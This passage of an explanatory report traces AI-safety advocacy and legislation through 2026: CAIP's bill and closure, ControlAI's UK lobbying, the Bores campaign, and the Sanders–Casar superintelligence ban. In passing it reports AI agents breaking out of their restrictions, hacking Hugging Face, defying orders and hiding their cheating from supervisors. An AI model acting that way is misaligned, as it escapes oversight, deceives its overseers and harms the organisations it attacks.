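The Center for AI Policy wrote its own bill to show Congress what a strong AI safety law might look like. The center's *Release* (2024) announced the first version in April. The bill would have created a federal agency to regulate frontier AI, with a permit system, hardware monitoring, criminal penalties and emergency powers. It had no sponsors in Congress when it came out, according to a Politico Pro passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

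In April 2025 CAIP rewrote the bill to appeal to Republicans, who now controlled Congress. The new version would require every developer of a frontier model to pass an audit by private auditors. A small government office would check the audits and could block a model's release if its audit seemed inadequate. Wholesalers would have to report when they sold 100 or more AI chips in a quarter. Groups of people who had lost at least $1 billion in an AI disaster could sue, and the government could step in quickly if an AI system was escaping human control.

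The bill wouldn't have stopped anyone from training a model. Green-Lowe thought a worldwide moratorium would probably protect people better if governments could enact and enforce one, but he saw no way to help make that happen. His staff got "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting" when they raised a ban or a pause with congressional aides, but aides invited them back to meet more senior colleagues when they talked about mandatory audits. He also argued that the bill would prepare the government for a pause, because officials would already know who owned the chips and would have hired people who understood them.

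CAIP averaged about six full-time staff and, by its own count, had held 406 meetings with congressional offices by May 2025. It had also run 20 events, including one where students from 14 universities showed congressional staff what dangerous AI could do. Green-Lowe was surprised by how many aides had never heard that AI might be catastrophic.

He claims that CAIP directly changed three bills, though none of them passed. In each case, the congressional office drafting the bill accepted CAIP's edits, for example to give a safety office more power or to protect its officials' financial independence. He wouldn't name the congressional offices because that would break Washington's rules of discretion, so outsiders can't check the claim.

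CAIP also publicly endorsed about a dozen bills. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check who their customers are. Green-Lowe thought it was "pretty insane" that no other group had endorsed it. The bill was cheap and uncontroversial, so it should have been easy to support. The lack of other endorsements is evidence for his complaint that few people in AI safety were doing this kind of routine political work.

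### Why CAIP closed

CAIP, the rationalist community's main lobby group, needed about $1.6 million a year. In 2024 donors had written six-figure cheques after half-hour video calls, but in 2025 its income fell by more than half. By May it had $150,000 left, and it shut down soon afterwards. Green-Lowe had asked several organisations and some of the community's best-known members for money without success, including Open Philanthropy, MIRI and Scott Alexander.

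Some of the people he approached said they had better uses for the money, and some had heard that CAIP wasn't a good investment. Some said politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer. This last reason resembles Yudkowsky's doubts in 2006 about political movements more than it resembles the norm about political discussion.

Williams (2025), a former employee, gave a more critical account that September in *The Center for AI Policy Has Shut Down*. Williams reported that several people familiar with the funding had blamed CAIP's own mistakes, above all hiring too fast. Some staff didn't suit their jobs, colleagues disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two founding members left early. Other advocacy groups had raised money without obvious trouble, so donors can't have opposed advocacy as such. Williams wrote that "we don't really know" whether CAIP had made any difference.

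Green-Lowe published his lessons in seven posts, which *An Activist View of AI Governance* collects. He estimates that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate and thinks it should have three advocates for every researcher. He argues that good ideas don't spread by themselves and that much of the research is too abstract for a legislator to use. He lists policies that researchers have proposed but nobody has drafted or promoted. He blames the funders, who employ many academics but few people with political experience and, he thinks, evaluate grants too informally.

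Williams suspects that the true ratio is nearer five to one, and estimates that under 3 per cent of AI safety spending goes to direct advocacy. That figure is very rough, as Williams's 90 per cent confidence range is 1 to 15 per cent. Both authors had also just lost jobs in advocacy, which gave them a reason to think it deserved more money. Their best evidence is how little time the people they lobbied had for the subject. Green-Lowe estimates that a typical congressional aide can spend 20 to 30 minutes a year thinking about AI, which isn't enough to read even one long research paper.

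### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI had far more success in London, and with a blunter message. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote the 2023 treaty draft. The group publishes its results on the Alignment Forum and says its work led to hearings in the Canadian parliament, where Bourgon testified. It is best described as an ally of the rationalists, since it shares MIRI's goal but recruits supporters almost entirely from outside the community.

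ControlAI's staff started with no contacts in the British parliament and wrote to every member. Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser, held more than 150 meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were first briefings, and lawmakers themselves attended 126 of them. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the first ten supporters were the hardest to win because nobody wanted to be early. After 40 or 50 had signed, they began introducing ControlAI to colleagues, and each new supporter took less work.

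ControlAI asked lawmakers to sign a short public statement. It notes that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, adds that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. The MPs and staff who first saw the statement all predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 lawmakers had signed by December 2025.

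The signatories include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an EA Forum comparison with other British campaigns, reports 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, of whom 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The 93 were split almost equally between the two houses, so about 7 per cent of MPs had signed. In July, Fortune (2026) still reported "more than 125", which suggests that growth had slowed.

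ControlAI (2026) reports that about half of the parliamentarians it briefs sign on as supporters. It had briefed over 150 in Britain, which at that rate would give about 75 supporters, but it had more than 110. The rest presumably signed because colleagues or constituents had persuaded them. Colleagues probably mattered more, as García Martínez's account suggests, since constituents sent over 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website and the EA Forum comparison attributes only 5 to 10 signatures to them.

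With fewer than 15 staff, ControlAI had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. It had one employee each in Canada and Germany, where the number of lawmakers briefed had risen from about 50 to over 100 in two months. It also credits its campaign with two debates in the House of Lords. All these numbers come from ControlAI, whose published summary doesn't name its funders or give its budget.

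Green-Lowe and García Martínez were asking for different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about how frank a lobbyist can be. ControlAI's statement doesn't mention a ban, and García Martínez says she and her colleagues could focus on a prohibition only once lawmakers understood the problem better. Green-Lowe was asking aides to consider a bill that their bosses might have to defend against the AI companies, whereas a British backbencher risks little by signing a statement. Their experiences suggest that lobbyists can talk about extinction without ending a meeting, but that asking for a ban right away might end it.

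García Martínez had also expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react differently, but she found that party made little difference. A lawmaker's background mattered more, such as whether they had studied computer science or had a child who worked in technology. She advises lobbyists to give every party the same message, partly because politicians will notice if the messages differ. The norm on LessWrong would hardly have discouraged this kind of lobbying, since it doesn't require anyone to join a side.

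### The book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares took MIRI's case to the public in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI treated the book as part of its campaign, and its website offers readers longer answers to objections and the draft treaty with the 15-seat council. The website also asks people to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others do the same.

The book became a New York Times bestseller, so it reached many people who had never heard of LessWrong. Endorsements from outsiders also helped, including those of Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre. But Shanahan wrote in his endorsement that he was sceptical that AI would lead to extinction, so not everyone who praised the book agreed with its conclusion, much less supported a ban.

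The book's effect on policy is also hard to measure. Lawmakers who publicly opposed superintelligence in 2026 had many other reasons to worry about AI, including attacks by AI agents on real organisations. A book can make a lobbyist's introduction easier, and an official who has read it needs less explanation, but sales figures would not measure either effect.

### Carrick Flynn's campaign

The main precedent for electoral work came from effective altruists. Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI governance at Oxford and at CSET but had never held office, ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022. He campaigned mostly on preventing pandemics. Protect Our Future, a political action committee financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million to help him, a very large sum for a House primary. Many effective altruists also gave their own money after reading appeals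 on the EA Forum.

Flynn came second with about 18 per cent of the vote, behind Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, who got about 37 per cent. The money made him well known in the district, but voters and rival candidates asked why Bankman-Fried, a stranger to them, was spending his cryptocurrency fortune on so many advertisements. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud, which made his political donations look even worse.

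### Alex Bores's campaign

Alex Bores was a much stronger candidate. A New York State Assembly member and former computer engineer, he wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. Eric Neyman, an alignment researcher who had been writing about political donations for years, posted *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* on LessWrong the day Bores announced his run for Congress in Manhattan. Neyman (2025) called it one of the best donation opportunities he had ever come across.

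Neyman also warned readers that donations are public and might affect their careers. In *Eric Neyman's Shortform*, he made another appeal, for the Californian state senator Scott Wiener. He suggested that people in federal policy consider waiting until Nancy Pelosi, who held the seat, had announced her retirement, because officials might resent anyone who backed her challenger.

Leading the Future made Bores its main target, and supporters argued that this made the race more important than a single seat. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an EA Forum appeal, argued that other politicians would be less willing to regulate AI if the industry crushed him. It also complained that the advertisements against him didn't mention his views on AI safety. One group attacked him for having worked at the data company Palantir even though, by the appeal's account, Palantir sponsored the group.

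Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, and AI interest groups on both sides spent roughly $20 million in total, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*. Other AI groups therefore spent about $12 million, presumably most of it supporting him. AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, an automated news summary, puts spending by the groups supporting him higher, at $19.3 million. On either figure, AI groups spent more for Bores than against him.

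Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly. AInauten reports the count as 39.1 per cent to 35.0, but its numbers need checking against the official result. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warned against treating the result as a simple victory for the AI industry. Lasher was the chosen successor of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and a group backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help him, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. That was more than Leading the Future spent attacking Bores.

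Bores's race, like Flynn's, shows that a lot of outside money may not beat a candidate with strong local support. It doesn't show that supporting AI regulation loses votes. Bores did much better than Flynn, probably because he already held office and had gotten a law passed. It's unclear how much of his support came from rationalists. LessWrong readers gave money early, but the large sums came from political groups with ties to Anthropic.

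### A coalition with high standards of honesty

In elections, rationalists also had to deal with the problem Yudkowsky described in 2007. People who donate to a candidate want that candidate to win, so they have a reason to keep quiet about the candidate's faults. If a whole forum does this, its readers can no longer trust what they read there about politics.

In December 2025 Raemon, a member of LessWrong's team who had donated to Bores, looked for a way around this in *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?* (Raemon, 2025). Raemon wanted a powerful political bloc that would stop anyone from building dangerous AI and improve government more generally, while its members stayed honest and reasoned well. But Raemon thought the obvious ways of building one would destroy what was good about the rationalists' intellectual life. One idea in the discussion was to write down exacting standards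 and tell candidates seeking support to expect public scrutiny.

This was a big change from 2021, when Raemon had told people who came to LessWrong to argue about a current controversy to start with other topics, but the worry about what politics does to reasoning was the same. The plan has a weakness, since a coalition that publishes its doubts about its own candidates gives their opponents material for advertisements, and candidates might prefer donors who ask for less. The post was a proposal with no staff or budget, so the plan is still untested.

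### Which methods got results?

The efforts produced very different things:

| Effort | Link to rationalists | Main output | Who counted it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI at the Senate, 2023 | MIRI itself | One forum and a written statement | Public record | No comprehensive AI law |
| CAIP, 2023–2025 | Rationalist director | 406 meetings | CAIP | Edits to three bills that failed |
| ControlAI, from 2024 | Ally | 125 British signatories by May 2026 | ControlAI, though signatories are public | Two debates in the Lords |
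| The book, 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | A bestseller | Bestseller lists | Not measurable |
| Flynn, 2022 | Effective altruist | About 18 per cent of the vote | Election officials | Lost |
| Bores, 2026 | LessWrong donors among many others | About 35 per cent of the vote | Press count | Lost |

The two meeting counts aren't comparable. CAIP tried to see most of the aides responsible for AI about once a quarter, so its 406 meetings include many repeat visits. García Martínez mostly counted first briefings, nearly all with the politicians themselves. Each of her meetings was probably worth more, though an aide who works on AI bills can be more useful than a lawmaker with no interest in them.

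Public endorsements are the best-documented success, because anyone can check who signed. But an endorsement is easier to give than a vote, and ControlAI can't take credit for all of them. García Martínez herself mentions two other causes. Sexualised deepfakes led some politicians to question existing law, and the speed of AI progress made the subject feel urgent. CAIP closed before most of this happened. Its staff might have met fewer blank stares if they had still been visiting the same offices in the summer of 2026, after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face.

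## How have policymakers received the calls for a ban?

People laughed in 2023 when a reporter at the White House first raised the idea of halting AI. By September 2026, lawmakers had introduced bills to ban superintelligence in both the US Congress and the British parliament. Neither is likely to become law soon, and President Trump wants to encourage superintelligence. Allies of the rationalists drafted the British bill, but the American sponsors' announcements don't connect any rationalist group with theirs. The sponsors mostly point to the AI hacking incidents of summer 2026.

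### The White House briefing of March 2023

On 30 March 2023, the day after TIME published Yudkowsky's demand for an indefinite worldwide halt, Peter Doocy of Fox News raised it at the White House press briefing. He told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert from MIRI expected everyone on Earth to die without such a pause, and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. People in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre remarked on his delivery, then said the administration already had a process under way to deal with AI's risks and opportunities.

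Doocy's deadpan phrasing invited the laughter, so the laughter isn't good evidence of what reporters thought about the danger. Jean-Pierre's answer is more informative, because she neither accepted nor rejected a pause. When a reporter asked President Biden a few days later whether AI was dangerous, he said it could be, but that this remained to be seen.

Over the next two years, American officials who wanted to act on AI mostly chose testing and reporting, as in Biden's executive order. Some of them were Republicans, including Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who sponsored the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill that would have the Department of Energy evaluate the largest models. MIRI says that members of both houses of Congress have asked it for legislative proposals. These requests don't imply support, but they suggest that MIRI now has some of the standing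 it lacked in the 2000s.

Most of Congress had still said little about advanced AI at the start of 2026. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a LessWrong post from that January, used one language model to look up every member's public statements on AI and another to score them. The search found nothing substantial from about 150 members, and few of the others had said anything that took human-level AI seriously. Those few came from both parties, although the members most worried about extinction were mostly Democrats. Language models make mistakes and politicians don't say everything they believe, so a single member's score means little. But the overall results are consistent with Green-Lowe's experience lobbying for CAIP, when he was surprised by how many aides had never heard that AI might be catastrophic.

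### How Sanders came to propose a ban

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, was one of the members who had spoken up. He told the Senate on 25 February 2026 that AI and robotics were the beginning of the most profound technological revolution in world history (*Artificial Intelligence*, Congressional Record, 2026).

A month later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed to stop the construction of new data centres until Congress had passed AI safeguards. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by Sanders's office, they presented this as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity". The moratorium would have slowed AI indirectly, since companies could have kept training in the data centres they already had.

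On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office, they described how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had broken out of their restrictions in July, and how OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. They also quoted promises from Meta to "stop development" of AI that it couldn't operate safely, from OpenAI to halt, and from Anthropic to pause or delay new models if its safeguards fell behind. They complained that none of the three companies had taken meaningful steps to keep its word.

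### What the bill would do

Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, with a narrower definition of superintelligence than they had first given. Their early summary had covered systems that merely match human performance. Their release that day, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed it "across most domains".

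The bill also covers weaker systems, and it uses a different test for each kind:

| Kind of system | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Exceeds human performance in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | Permanent ban |
| System with a "precursor" trait | Has any one of six listed traits | Ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying it |
| Advanced AI | Took 10^25 or more operations to train | Pause, then permission from a new department |

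The precursor traits are abilities that the sponsors think could lead to superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they include an AI's ability to deceive humans, to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify its own functions.

The pause on advanced AI would begin at once. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That could take a while. The Department of Homeland Security opened within four months of the 2002 law that created it, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies, and there are no comparable agencies for AI.

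After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would have to submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. The department could also inspect models and order a company to disconnect a dangerous one from the internet, change it or disable it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

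Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide explains that this would apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals with no company, if they break the law recklessly. In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that anyone set out to build a superintelligence. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", losing its authorisation to operate and the intellectual property and assets involved in the violation.

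The bill is milder than MIRI's draft treaty in two ways. Its threshold for advanced AI is ten times as high as the treaty's limit on new models. It would also let companies resume frontier training once officials had written rules, whereas MIRI wants a halt that lasts until people know how to align a superintelligence. If the new department approved a method that didn't work, companies could follow the rules and still build something dangerous.

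### The problem of China

Because an American law can't stop a Chinese company, the bill would require the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements against superintelligence. It would also make export controls part of the policy. Sanders thinks such agreements are realistic. In an Associated Press interview carried by the Los Angeles Times, he said that Ronald Reagan had understood the need to negotiate with Gorbachev over nuclear weapons, and added, "I think we can do that again now."

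Reagan didn't disarm while he waited for Gorbachev, however, whereas Sanders and Casar would stop American companies first and then ask other countries to follow. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. He replied that no other industry is allowed to choose its own level of risk. That is a good answer to companies that prefer voluntary promises, but it doesn't address what China would do. MIRI's treaty team estimated that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and the new department might need longer than that to hire its staff.

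Sanders could reply that China would be catching up to a technology that nobody can control, so there is less to lose by stopping. He urged Trump to work with Xi Jinping, who was visiting Washington that week, on limits that included a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked only for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". The two requests are compatible, since a ban would need inspections, but Khanna's would be much easier for both governments to accept.

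### Who supports the bill?

Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or terribly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, thought the present course would most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

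In their two September announcements, the sponsors did not credit MIRI, ControlAI or any other rationalist or allied group with drafting or endorsing the bill. Sanders's staff may have taken private advice, and some of the employees who signed may be rationalists, but the public evidence is not enough to call this a rationalist bill.

Some of the bill's ideas have a rationalist history. Casar told reporters, according to Common Dreams, that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human input. Yudkowsky's 2006 argument centred on that process. The compute threshold, however, came from GovAI and other governance researchers, and the European Union already uses the same number, 10^25.

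Even some people who worry about superintelligence did not support the calls for a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking the subject seriously, but he preferred a "more measured approach". Three weeks earlier, he had called for an enforceable agreement between Trump and Xi.

Sanders and Casar were part of a much larger group of politicians who wanted to do something about AI, most of whom asked for less than a ban. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a House discussion draft with a title on governing frontier AI, which defines safety incidents and independent organisations that verify what developers do. Earlier in September, ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to fast-track pending AI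 oversight bills, ExecutiveGov reports. Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to regulate AI, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered his officials to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies. Both men may run for president in 2028.

Opponents of the bill stressed AI's potential benefits. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, said in a statement that banning advances in AI would be "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He expected more capable systems to speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Casar also hopes for medical breakthroughs, and points out that the bill would not pause all AI. They disagree about how much of the benefit requires more capable general models. A company could still train a specialised medical model below the threshold, but it would have to wait to train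 anything larger. Nobody knows whether the smaller specialised models or the larger ones would produce more cures.

### Would it ban AI that people already use?

Del Schlangen argued in the libertarian magazine Reason on 19 November 2026 that the bill would outlaw systems that already exist. He pointed to its ban on developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of the precursor traits. The first trait listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

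Schlangen's best evidence comes from the bill's sponsors. When they introduced it, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are among the traits the bill lists. If both statements are true, frontier companies would be breaking the law on the day it took effect, because they already possess systems it bans.

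Two weeks earlier, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had strengthened Schlangen's case. By his account, it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. He grants that people could argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But the bill also covers a system that automates research, and it sets no minimum amount of automation.

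He also objects that the bill never defines recursive self-improvement, although stopping it is one of the sponsors' main aims. The bill relies instead on the list of traits, and defines a precursor as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. A court would have to decide what that phrase means for a technology nobody has built.

Casar had already said openly that the bill would "immediately halt" some dangerous abilities, including AI that develops new AI in place of humans, so he would probably not deny that it affects existing systems. The sponsors also expect the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a company could keep a model if it took out the forbidden part. But a model that writes software well can usually help with AI research too, because much of that research is writing software. Removing only one of these abilities may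 be impossible with current methods.

The wording could also discourage safety testing. A company that tests its model and publishes evidence that the model speeds up AI research gives prosecutors proof that it knew. A company that never runs the test can claim ignorance, although willful ignorance may not be much of a defence. The sponsors could fix this by setting a measurable level of automation and giving companies time to comply. Schlangen's objection is therefore strong against the present text but much weaker against banning superintelligence.

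### Trump's refusal

On 22 September, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump said of superintelligence at the UN General Assembly, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He told the delegates that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China and would stay there.

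In the same speech, Trump announced the change of name from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. Common Dreams concluded that he didn't know superintelligence already had a specific meaning. If so, he was refusing to restrict AI in general, without having considered MIRI's argument that a machine smarter than people would kill them. Sanders told the Associated Press that Trump had "very little understanding" of the issue and was mainly worried about the economic effects of a slowdown.

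Trump has taken some action on AI. In June 2026 he signed an executive order for a voluntary process in which developers share frontier models with the government before releasing them. In September he announced plans for an AI Force and for an official to lead federal AI policy. These measures give officials more information, but companies can decline to share their models.

Trump's reasoning fits the first of Katja Grace's games, the arms race, in which each side does better by building AI whatever the other does. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes something closer to her suicide race. It argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing an uncontrollable technology that could extinguish humanity, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. The two positions differ mainly over the factual question of whether the winner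 of the race would control what it had built, which Trump's speech assumed and the commentary rules out. A government that is unsure whether it could keep control will want evidence before it gives up a lead.

### The British bill

British politicians had more reason to expect legislation, because the Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) reports that by December 2025 the government had still not introduced a bill on advanced AI, and blames competing priorities. Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* reports that MPs were increasingly criticising ministers' assurances that existing rules were sufficient.

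ControlAI, which had by then collected more than 100 lawmakers' signatures, wrote its own bill. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped write it, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would prohibit the development of superintelligent AI in the United Kingdom, create new criminal offences, and monitor and restrict the precursors to such AI. It would also have Britain begin leading negotiations on an international agreement.

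The Labour MP Alex Sobel took up a campaign group's proposed UK ban on superintelligent AI as the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) gave 8 September as the date for its introduction. MLex noted that members often propose bills of this type to raise awareness, and the law firm Pinsent Masons says they rarely pass, partly for lack of parliamentary time.

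The bill did well as publicity. TIME, which had published Yudkowsky's article three years earlier, covered the bill and the American plan together on the day the bill was due. In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) linked both bills to growing fears that powerful systems would escape human control.

Supporters of a ban think the timing may improve. A parliamentarian with a bill on superintelligence wrote in PoliticsHome that the new British government had given AI policy a place in the Cabinet, and that Britain would chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The writer admitted that the bill might not produce an international agreement by itself, but wanted it to force ministers to face the threat. The RUSI commentary points out that Britain's AI Security Institute only does research and tests models that companies volunteer, so it has no power to stop anyone.

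Britain would lose relatively little from a ban, because most frontier developers work in the United States and China. The main exception, London-based Google DeepMind, could move the forbidden work to California. A British ban is therefore easier to pass than an American one but less useful, and the bill's value depends almost entirely on whether other countries copy it.

### Europe and the G20

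European law regulates the training of frontier AI models but doesn't prohibit it. Some European campaigners have asked for international prohibitions instead. One of them, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, runs the French Center for AI Safety, a think tank that works for such rules. It helped organise the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which launched at the UN in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, including ten Nobel laureates.

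The call asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI should never do and what no one should ever do with it, but left the exact list to them. This is a shrewder request than a halt in one respect, because a diplomat can support a ban on, say, letting AI launch nuclear weapons without taking a position on superintelligence. However, governments can also satisfy it more easily with an agreement that changes little.

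The G20 moved in the opposite direction. According to Forkast, all its members endorsed the Carolina Principles on 1 and 2 September 2026. The principles advise against creating new regulatory bodies for AI and recommend leaving it to each industry's existing regulators. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser and one of the hosts, said policymakers shouldn't treat every new technology as "a first-of-a-kind policy problem".

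MIRI argues that superintelligence is a first-of-a-kind problem because people won't be able to learn from a fatal mistake. A regulator for aircraft or medicines can wait for an accident and change the rules. Sanders and Casar announced their plan for a Department of Artificial Intelligence the day after the meeting ended, although the American hosts had just persuaded the other governments to advise against such a plan. The meeting's principles aren't binding, and Britain could try to reopen the subject when it takes the chair.

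### After the midterms

Sanders and Casar had said that their bill should be a top priority if Democrats won Congress, which they did in November. Soon after the election, and the day after METR published its estimate for Anthropic, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). In a podcast interview released on 11 November, he suggested a "skinny bill" against RSI, which he thought might even get some Republican support. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, so he hadn't yet solved the problem of definition that Schlangen raised a week later.

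A narrower bill makes tactical sense because it drops the new Cabinet department, which Republicans would dislike most, and keeps the part that matters most to people who fear a sudden jump in intelligence. But it would be harder to enforce than a limit on computation. Inspectors can count the chips a company uses, but the company's own researchers may not agree on how much of their work the AI did.

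Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, went further in late November and demanded a pause and a ban before 2027. The outgoing Congress sits until 3 January, so she was asking Republicans who had just lost their majority to pass one of the most restrictive technology laws in American history within six weeks. She was probably trying to draw attention.

Tom's Guide reports that the September bill remains in committee. If it hasn't passed by 3 January, it lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In the new Congress it would usually need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and then Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Without votes from many Republicans, a ban can't become law before Trump leaves office in January 2029.

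Sanders seems to be planning for that date too. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that he wants presidential candidates to take up the subject now. The midterm results don't guarantee that they will. Candidates backed by Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, won most of their races, and many Democrats who campaigned against data centres have never mentioned extinction.

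### What caused the change in 2026?

Politicians themselves most often gave the hacking incidents as the explanation. In an interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar complained that almost every few days a company admitted its models had escaped human control or defied orders. The ten House members who wanted faster action also cited escaping agents. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described how the agents had tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors, behavior that rationalists had long warned about.

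The incidents can't explain why Sanders became interested, because he gave his Senate speech in February and proposed a pause on construction in March, months before the July attack on Hugging Face. They may explain why he then proposed banning the technology itself, and why colleagues who had ignored the subject joined him. But politicians also choose reasons that voters will recognise, so a press release that features the incidents prominently doesn't prove that they changed his mind.

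The findings in the March bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), begin with earlier warnings of catastrophe from experts and industry leaders. By September, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were all calling for more government oversight, which made it difficult for opponents to dismiss the danger as something invented by people who hate technology. Sanders used the executives' admissions to argue for a ban, which most of them would oppose.

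Anger about data centres probably did more to draw an audience for the bill than to shape its contents. In a poll by the Associated Press and two research centres, 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41 per cent a year before. Opposition to data centres also gave Sanders common ground with Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser. But people angry about electricity bills have no particular reason to want a ban on AI that deceives people or improves itself, so a politician responding only to that anger would have stopped at the March bill.

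Rationalist advocacy is easiest to trace in Britain. ControlAI had more than 100 signatures by December 2025, seven months before the Hugging Face attack, so its briefings could win support without a dramatic incident. It then drafted the bill that Sobel introduced. ControlAI's backers include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Tallinn has also given a great deal of money to MIRI, so ControlAI and the rationalists share a funder as well as ideas.

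The influence is less direct in the United States. The March bill quoted the 2023 and 2025 open letters, whose best-known signatories were scientists and businessmen, and the September bill used concepts that rationalists had discussed for twenty years. Some of the company leaders' warnings may also have come from rationalist ideas, since Shane Legg of DeepMind came across the idea of human-level AI in a talk by Yudkowsky. The four causes therefore overlap, and assigning each a percentage makes little sense.

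Researchers and activists had the idea of a ban ready before 2026. The order of events suggests that the incidents then made it seem urgent, and that politicians could appeal to voters whom data centres had already made angry with AI companies. This is still a guess about motives. Comparing the congressional offices that ControlAI and MIRI briefed with the members who eventually support a ban would be a better test, particularly if it separated the offices the two groups briefed before July 2026 from those that called the groups afterwards.

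## What did the late entry cost, and was the warning about politics right?

By entering late, rationalists probably missed a chance to gain experience and prepare, more than a chance to pass a law. Before 2022 few officials would have listened to them, and some who did might have wanted superintelligence for their own country. But rationalists could have learned how legislatures work, and drafted a treaty, without alarming anyone. Yudkowsky's warning about politics has come partly true, since people in AI safety now accuse one another of hiding their beliefs and of arguing like soldiers. In the US Congress, support for a ban on superintelligence has so far come from the left.

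### What more time might have bought

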